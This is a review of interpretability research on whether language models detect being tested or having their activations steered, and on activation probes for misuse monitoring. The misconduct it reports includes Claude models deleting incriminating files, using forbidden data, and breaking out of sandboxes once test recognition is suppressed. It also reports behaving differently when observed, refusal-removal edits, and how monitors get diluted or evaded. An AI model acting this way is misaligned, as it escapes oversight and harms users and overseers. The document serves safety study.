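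Another set contained an accidental shortcut. Its prompts began with one of two words, and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, so high scores on that set mean little. On WildChat, the best probe reached 0.794 and the best lens score was 0.821. The methods detected some signal there, but not reliably enough to check an individual conversation.

One of the ten probes used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues. Its median AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet among the steering directions Donnelly and colleagues tried that left the model's performance intact, this one was the most effective. Pushing towards "test" raised how often the sign appeared on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2 per cent. Researchers could therefore control the behaviour along a direction that failed to detect it, whereas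 the usual warning about probes is that a model may not use a property they can detect. One possible explanation is that later layers respond to a strong push along this direction, while the natural differences between prompts lie mostly along others.

The detectors' failure is more informative than a success would have been, because planted behaviour is often easier to find than natural behaviour and this model relied on conspicuous cues. However, the extra training may have changed how the model encodes recognition, which would put methods built on the original model at a disadvantage.

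Even if probes respond to the format of prompts, activations still carry information that separates typical tests from typical chats, and altering test-related information can still change what some models do. But researchers can't yet use a probe to tell whether a model took a particular prompt for a test. They also can't assume that a model noticed nothing because it didn't mention a test.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

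Research on awareness of internal states has the same difficulty with labels, since nobody knows the right answer when a model describes its internal state. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the internal state himself. In a concept-injection experiment, researchers find a direction for a concept such as bread by comparing prompts about it with neutral ones, then steer the model along that direction.

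Researchers tell a model that they may have planted a thought, and ask whether it notices one and what it is about. They alter the model's activations in some trials but not in others. Since the text is identical in both cases, a model that answers "yes" more often when its activations have been altered must be responding to that change.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, with almost no false alarms. When they failed, they sometimes denied noticing anything, or recognised the concept only after they had begun to talk about it. When the concept was planted at high strength, they wrote about it obsessively without reporting anything unusual. Lindsey also saw false alarms in some versions that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful.

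Naming an injected concept is weaker evidence of self-monitoring than detecting the injection. Adding a direction for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", so it can give the right name without monitoring its internal state. To detect the injection, it has to respond to something abnormal in that state.

Even apparent detection of injections could occur simply because strong steering pushes a model towards "yes" whatever the question. In 2025, Victor Godet found that steering Mistral-22B pushed it towards "yes" both when asked about an injection and when asked absurd questions, such as whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. However, in a later test that didn't require a yes-or-no answer, he found that a model could still detect injections better than chance.

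*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by changing when the model is steered. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it read the first part of a conversation and stopped before it answered, so the model could detect the injection only through the stored results of its earlier processing. It reported 0.3 per cent of injections by default, and 39.9 per cent when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in a language model. The middle layers showed signs of detection even when the model answered "no".

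*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two open models to test a subtler alternative, that a steered model finds the conversation itself improbable and infers from this that something is wrong. This inference seems to account for some of the detections but not all. The models could often tell that something had happened but made up what it was, which supports treating detection and naming as separate abilities.

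### Detection after removing refusal

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how detection works. The researchers mainly studied Gemma3-27B, using 500 concepts. They suspected that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts, which would hide its ability to detect an injection, so in one test they removed the refusal direction, following Arditi and colleagues. The table compares the three versions of the model. The base model's detection rate is approximate because it varied slightly with steering strength.

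| Version of Gemma3-27B | Injections detected | False alarms | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42.3% | not compared here |
| After instruction training | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Instruction-trained, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The base model said "yes" 40 per cent of the time both with and without an injection, so it showed no ability to detect injections. Removing refusal made the trained model say "yes" more often in both cases, but the gap between the two rates grew from 10.8 to 56.5 percentage points. A general push towards "yes" would not widen the gap like this. Macar and colleagues saw similar results in four more models.

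At the rates in the table, such reports would make an unreliable alarm for tampering. If someone altered a model's activations in 10 of every 1,000 sessions, the version without refusal would correctly report about 6 of them and raise about 72 false alarms, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be right. Removing refusal also removes a safeguard. The ordinary version raised no false alarms but missed almost nine in ten injections. These figures apply to real tampering only if it resembles the injection of a single concept, which nobody has shown.

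Macar and colleagues traced the model's detection of injections to two groups of features in its MLPs. The first group, which they call gates, is active by default and promotes the answer "no". The second is a very large group of features that each respond weakly to injections along particular directions and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their uninjected values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1 per cent of the time.

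This mechanism also counts against the explanation that some concepts simply lie along a "yes" direction. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered the model from A to B and then from B to A. In 23.3 per cent of pairs, steering either way triggered a report, which could not happen if detection depended on the projection onto a single direction.

Models seem to fall short at detection partly because they don't readily report what they detect. A single vector, trained on 400 concepts and left switched on, raised detection of 100 other concepts by 74.7 points without adding false alarms. Macar and colleagues review work by Rivera and Africa (2026), who fine-tuned models to detect steering up to 95.5 per cent of the time and found that the fine-tuning weakened refusal.

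A model may therefore notice an intervention, which could complicate interpretability research. If it does, an experiment that steers a model to see how it behaves "in deployment" might add a new cue that something is unusual. The injections in these experiments are still highly artificial, and Macar and colleagues warn that the same mechanism may play no part in reports about states that arise naturally.

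### The claim of a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues propose a broader account of which internal states a model can report. Their account borrows from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes consciously accessible information as brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning.

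The proposed counterpart in a language model is the J-space, the set of activations that one can build from a few of the Jacobian lens's word directions, usually no more than 25. To test whether the J-space has a special role, the researchers split each concept's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the direction's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and swapped in another item while it did so. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainders at the same overall strength.

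Models can also bring a concept into the J-space on request. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" halfway through an unrelated word. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept less prominent than telling it to think about the concept, but more prominent than giving no instruction.

Gurnee and colleagues identified a small group of attention heads that carry J-space content from one token to later ones. In concept injection tests, switching off these heads lowered the rate at which the model reported the planted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower it. The model's most likely next word on ordinary text changed at only 5 per cent of positions, so the edit had not simply broken the model.

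Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, and they differ over what the results establish in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory in neuroscience, call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain. A transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace, and the model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model.

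Patrick Butlin and three co-authors accept that some internal representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, and even less sure that they form the workspace described by the theory, in which separate modules all receive the same information. The method could exaggerate the unity because the lens selects directions for their influence on later words. Such directions should have wide effects even if each works through its own mechanism.

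The disagreement about experience is as much philosophical as empirical. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information is nothing more than that information entering a workspace. Butlin and colleagues treat subjective experience as a separate question and remain highly uncertain about it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

For security, the lens's blind spots matter more. It assigns directions only to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might run automatically, outside the J-space. A defender can therefore learn something from seeing "fake" or "manipulation" in the lens, but a list of harmless words doesn't prove that a model is safe.

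### What "emergent" awareness could mean

Researchers often call these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody deliberately trained models to have them, but the term doesn't explain where they come from. They could be a real capacity that appears in larger models or after a certain kind of training, a by-product of training on text about AI, or an artefact of how researchers measure them. These explanations make different predictions, and the evidence on awareness of testing suggests a different explanation from the evidence on awareness of internal states.

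If scale or later training produces a capacity, that capacity should be weak or absent in small or base models, grow from there, and depend on a mechanism that develops along the way. Detection of planted concepts fits the prediction about training well. Macar and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B and found that reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they shuffled the preferences randomly and repeated this stage, the gap between detections and false alarms almost vanished. The gates were also much weaker in the base version of Gemma.

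Evaluation awareness fits this account less well, because Heidari and colleagues found the signal in base models. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that it grows steadily with model size, from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. But they measured it with probes, so given Devbunova's objection, it is unclear whether larger models recognise tests better or only encode formats more cleanly. Qwen3-235B detected planted concepts better than Gemma3-27B, but the two models differ in much more than size.

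Training data contain a great deal of writing about AI tests and about machines that examine their own internal states. If awareness is a by-product of that text, base models should already associate test-like prompts with being tested, training on more text about evaluations should strengthen the association, and a model's reports about itself should depend on the kind of story it is telling. Each prediction has some support. The Olmo3 signal appears before any training as an assistant. Donnelly and colleagues taught a model a new response to tests by training it on invented documents. When Macar and colleagues presented concept injection as a story about an AI, the model began to report injections that had not happened.

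However, text alone can't explain accurate detection. A model that only repeated what AIs say in fiction would claim to notice a planted thought equally often with or without one, as the base version of Gemma did. The trained version made the claim more often when a thought had been planted, even though the prompt was the same in both cases. A model's training text may still supply the wording of its report, and perhaps the expectation that it can make one.

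If a result is an artefact, it should disappear under better controls, and different measurements of the same property should disagree. Many probe results on evaluation awareness fit this pattern. A standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of reformatted chat messages as tests, and the direction that separated tests from chats in Heidari and colleagues' study did no better than guessing in Donnelly and colleagues' study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers removed test-related directions. An artefact of probing can't explain this, although a side effect of the edit might. On internal states, the bias towards answering "yes" that Godet found is a real artefact, but it doesn't explain the absence of false alarms or detection in both of two opposite directions.

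The explanations can also combine. A base model could learn from text what tests look like, and later training could connect that knowledge to the assistant's own situation. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues report that the assistant's reactions to a user's message appear in the J-space only after training as an assistant. To separate the two contributions, researchers could remove writing about AI evaluations from the pretraining data, give the model the usual later training, and measure whether telling it that a conversation is a test still changes its behavior.

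## Evidence from deployed and frontier models

Most of the experiments on probes and interventions used open models, but most people use closed models such as Claude, Gemini and the GPT series. Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations, so evidence about what happens inside these models comes mainly from the companies that sell them. Much of it appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it.

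### Suppressing the signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an experiment on whether a commercial model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Four sparse autoencoder features became more active on tests of misconduct during the later stages of training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The finished model also often wrote that it was being tested.

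The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition: the four features, six others with related labels, and four vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. They then reran the tests while steering the model away from each direction. In the main test, the honeypot scenarios, the model acts as a company's assistant and can do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself.

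| Test | States that it is a test, unaltered | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing the most effective directions produced the 8–9 per cent rate. Suppressing most of the others produced rates between 1 and 5 per cent, or zero. The older Claude Sonnet 4, with nothing suppressed, took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypot scenarios and over 40 per cent of the research sabotage ones. Suppression made the newer model take misaligned actions more often, but still less often than Sonnet 4.

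Steering along ten random features caused no misaligned actions in the honeypot scenarios, so the strength of the steering alone doesn't explain the result. The random features matched the other autoencoder features in size but didn't match the four prompt-pair vectors, so they are a weaker control for those vectors. Anthropic also can't rule out that some directions mix recognition of tests with ethical judgement. The Jacobian lens experiment on the same model had the same problem and an effect of similar size.

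The samples are small. Zero misaligned actions in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and zero in 50 runs with a rate of up to about 6 per cent. The increase on research sabotage amounts to one or a few runs and could easily be due to chance.

In one honeypot scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed one of the prompt-pair vectors, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing them. Anthropic takes this as a hint that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, but adds that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In a longer automated audit, the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this broke the rules. In most of the new misconduct in these audits, the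 model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims.

An earlier snapshot from the same training run mentioned tests less often and misbehaved slightly more. Suppression also affected it much more strongly, in some cases raising its rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that some of the improvement during training probably came from recognising tests and some from better behaviour. That seems fair for these scenarios, but a model might represent tests in ways that the 14 directions don't capture, and testing a model with its suspicion steered down is still different from observing it in real use.

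The researchers also looked for unspoken suspicion without altering any activations. They compared the scores that the old and new models gave each possible next word, then exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new + α(new − old)

If a word scores 1 in the old model and 3 in the new one, it scores 5 when α is 1. Amplified this way, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began its answers by describing the scenario as designed to pressure it, in cases where the ordinary answer raised that suspicion later or not in its opening lines. But the method exaggerates every change that training made, and the amplified model also became blunter with users who got facts wrong.

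### Later Claude models

Anthropic has repeated the suppression experiment on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it extended the experiment to tests of deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding of "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important facts than in previous models, though it still called the effect modest. The effect has therefore gone in the same direction in several models, but Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models.

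Anthropic has also studied misconduct by examining models' internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a short secondary summary of the methods used on Claude Mythos Preview, lists autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions are transgressive. This resembles the gap between recognising harm and refusing it that Zhao and colleagues found in small open models.

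In the same commentary, thezvi predicted that future Opus models would get better at distinguishing tests from real use but mention it less. The prediction that they would mention it less has not held so far. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than recent models did, although one of Anthropic's automated audits found the opposite. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

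Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 was also among the models most suspicious that they were being tested, which makes the drop hard to interpret. Suppressing that suspicion in the same scenarios would help show how much of the drop would carry over to real use.

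The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Outside testers can find bad behaviour that a developer missed, but to check an experiment on internals they would need access to the model's activations as well as its answers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, warns that agreement among the evaluator models may reflect only a shared assumption, because most of them come from the same model family as the model under test. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often Opus 4.8 recognises tests.

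In 2026, Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, having previously rated it very low. It attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to evidence from model internals.

### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect misuse by users of a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use the model's activations to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in Gemini products. Probes are appealing mainly because of their low cost. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge each request.

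The work also exposed a failure that short test prompts would have hidden. A simple linear probe gives each token a score s and averages them:

average score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and it gives 4 to each token of a 50-token attack and −1 to each harmless token. The attack alone averages 4, but within 900,000 tokens of harmless code the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected instead computes a weighted average within a short window, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest value. A window inside the attack still scores 4, however long the surrounding text is.

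The table shows the error rates of six classifiers. The first three columns give the share of attacks each one missed, and the last gives the share of ordinary long inputs each one wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
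| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but a very long input can still dilute the signal from an attack. Training on long inputs largely solves this but multiplies the training cost by 22. The selected probe did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs.

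Using the highest score creates the opposite risk of false alarms, because a longer harmless text has more chances to cross the threshold. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 82.1 per cent of ordinary long inputs. The linear probe with a running average catches most attacks in the table, but it also flagged 75.4 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so a monitor's miss rate should be read together with its false alarm rate.

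The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected also missed about a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training data included some multi-turn attacks. It missed 42.5 per cent of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 20.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge. Fomin similarly found that injection probes on open models lost accuracy on datasets they were not trained on.

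Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of inputs, to Gemini. This cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Gemini for every input. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the exact ranking of the best methods is less certain than the finding that averaging fails on long inputs.

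Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic papers on similar classifiers, both led by Hoagy Cunningham. The 2025 paper describes probes that reuse activations the model has already computed. Combining a probe with a language model classifier kept most of the classifier's accuracy and used little more compute than the probe alone. The 2026 paper describes a probe that reads activations from every layer. The comparison on Gemini did not include this version, so it does not show whether reading more layers would have caught the attacks that the selected probe missed.

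### Rules built from smaller signals

A probe trained on a broad category such as "cybercrime" may learn the topic instead of the misuse. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, therefore train a classifier to detect smaller activities and topics, which they call cognitive elements, and combine them with logical rules. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, researchers presented the method at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, and it is still a research project.

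To capture an element such as making a threat, Rozenfeld and colleagues collect several hundred short examples. They ask the model to revise each one while thinking about threats, and record its activations as it writes. A small network then learns to estimate the probability of each of 23 elements as the model generates text. A rule fires when the right combination has appeared:

tax scam = threatening AND taxation

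phishing = creating content AND (telling someone to click OR asking them to provide something OR personal information)

An operator can change a rule without retraining the network and see which elements triggered an alarm. The rules and examples are plain text, so users of different models can share them, as security teams already share rules for spotting intrusions and malicious files.

On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's rules detected nine kinds of misuse with an AUROC of at least 0.98 each and flagged at most 2 per cent of closely related harmless conversations. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 35 per cent of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. The elements taken from English examples also worked in other languages, detecting 95 per cent of phishing conversations in Spanish and 86 per cent in Mandarin. When the researchers mixed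 harmless chat into the harmful conversations, GPT-4's detection rate as a judge fell to 12 per cent on those that fed delusions, while GAVEL still detected more than 85 per cent in every category.

These results come mostly from dialogues invented by GPT-4.1, which also wrote the training examples. GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of conversations in one more natural dataset and 8.8 per cent in another. Some rules are also broad. The rule for election propaganda requires only that the model is creating content and that the topic is electoral politics, so it also covers a pupil's essay about how voting works.

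GAVEL could raise more false alarms in long conversations because, in most of the experiments, it counted an element as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. Suppose a rule needs two elements and the network wrongly detects each one in 0.1 per cent of text segments, independently. After 100 segments, the chance that it has wrongly detected both is (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰)², or about 0.9 per cent. After 1,000 segments it is about 40 per cent, though Rozenfeld and colleagues did not test conversations that long. Counting only recent detections would reduce the risk, but it could miss scams that develop slowly.

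### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 100 of a million inputs are attacks (π = 0.0001), a monitor that detects 95 per cent of attacks and flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs will raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. For half of them to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 per cent, or 1 in 10,500 harmless inputs.

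The table applies the same invented rate of attacks to published error rates. The second row uses the selected Gemini probe's results on short inputs. The third combines GAVEL's worse false-positive rate on natural conversations with an assumed 95 per cent detection rate. In the last row, a second monitor checks every alarm from the first row, again with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

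| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Gemini probe, short inputs | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| GAVEL, more natural conversations | 95 | 87,991 | 0.1% |
| First monitor plus a second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The second check helps this much only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag innocent questions because they contain the word "exploit", the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. A language model that reads the text is a reasonable monitor to pair with a probe because it works differently, which may partly explain why the combination did well on Gemini.

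Developers can also adjust the threshold. Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set theirs. Anthropic has sometimes accepted more false alarms. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

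The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If every alarm led to a suspended account, the first monitor in the table would suspend about 100 innocent users for each attacker. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, which harms an innocent user much less than a suspension would. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop in blocks doesn't establish that they are, since a monitor can also raise fewer alarms by missing more attacks.

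Attackers who adapt to such monitors can make them less effective, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Who gains from publishing this research

Knowing how a model refuses requests could help a developer strengthen refusal or an attacker avoid triggering it. Barez and colleagues count this dual use as one of four kinds of risk from interpretability, along with false confidence, tools that fail in use, and money diverted from other safeguards.

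Barez and colleagues argue for restricting publication because detailed findings can help attackers. If the list of features a monitor checks becomes public, an attacker can look for inputs that don't activate them. Methods for correcting a fact stored in a model can also insert a false one. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety mechanisms, to withhold some of these analyses, and to help developers fix a flaw in a deployed model before describing it publicly.

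They nevertheless argue against restricting the research itself. Openness lets others replicate a result and find failures the first team missed. This argument is especially strong for closed models, because the developer usually runs the experiment, chooses what to report and has a commercial interest in the result. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, although the mechanism is in the other 70 per cent. An outsider can catch that mistake only if the team publishes what it examined and how.

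The record so far gives some support to publishing vulnerabilities. After researchers described glitch tokens and forged reasoning, both became much less effective against leading closed models. But these examples include only published attacks, and nobody can count the attackers who quietly used a finding, so the record is bound to make publication look safer than it is.

A developer can't recall or repair copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. The refusal edit of Arditi and colleagues still works on any such copy of the models they studied, and anyone running their own copy can leave off a monitor. Keeping the edit secret would not have protected these models for long, because fine-tuning on harmful answers also removes refusal and requires no knowledge of directions or activations. The practical decision for the developer is whether to release a model that would be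 dangerous without its safeguards.

Operators who serve an open model to the public are in a better position because they control the copy that their users reach and can add probes or GAVEL's rules to it. They depend on published research, since few of them could do it themselves. Sharing rules is also risky because attackers can read them too. Rozenfeld and colleagues argue that avoiding the elements in a rule would often defeat the purpose of an attack, since a scam that relies on threats can hardly work without making them. That is plausible for threats but less so for vague elements such as building trust. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the rules to future work.

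The developer of a closed model can act directly on a finding about its internals, while most attackers must first turn the finding into text they can send to the model. Some findings, such as the framings of Peng and colleagues, lead to text that works on many models. The case for delaying publication is strongest for these findings, because several developers may need to repair their models and can do so if they learn of the problem first. Delay helps much less when the flaw is in weights that are already public.

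Defenders don't benefit automatically either. Barez and colleagues report that automated auditing agents using current internal tools have so far shown no clear advantage over agents that only test behaviour. Some of these tools also need a lot of compute. Training the readable replacement network used to trace circuits can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model, and the largest commercial models are far bigger. Developers who rely on internals also have to maintain their tools for every new release, whereas an attacker needs only one method that works on one model.
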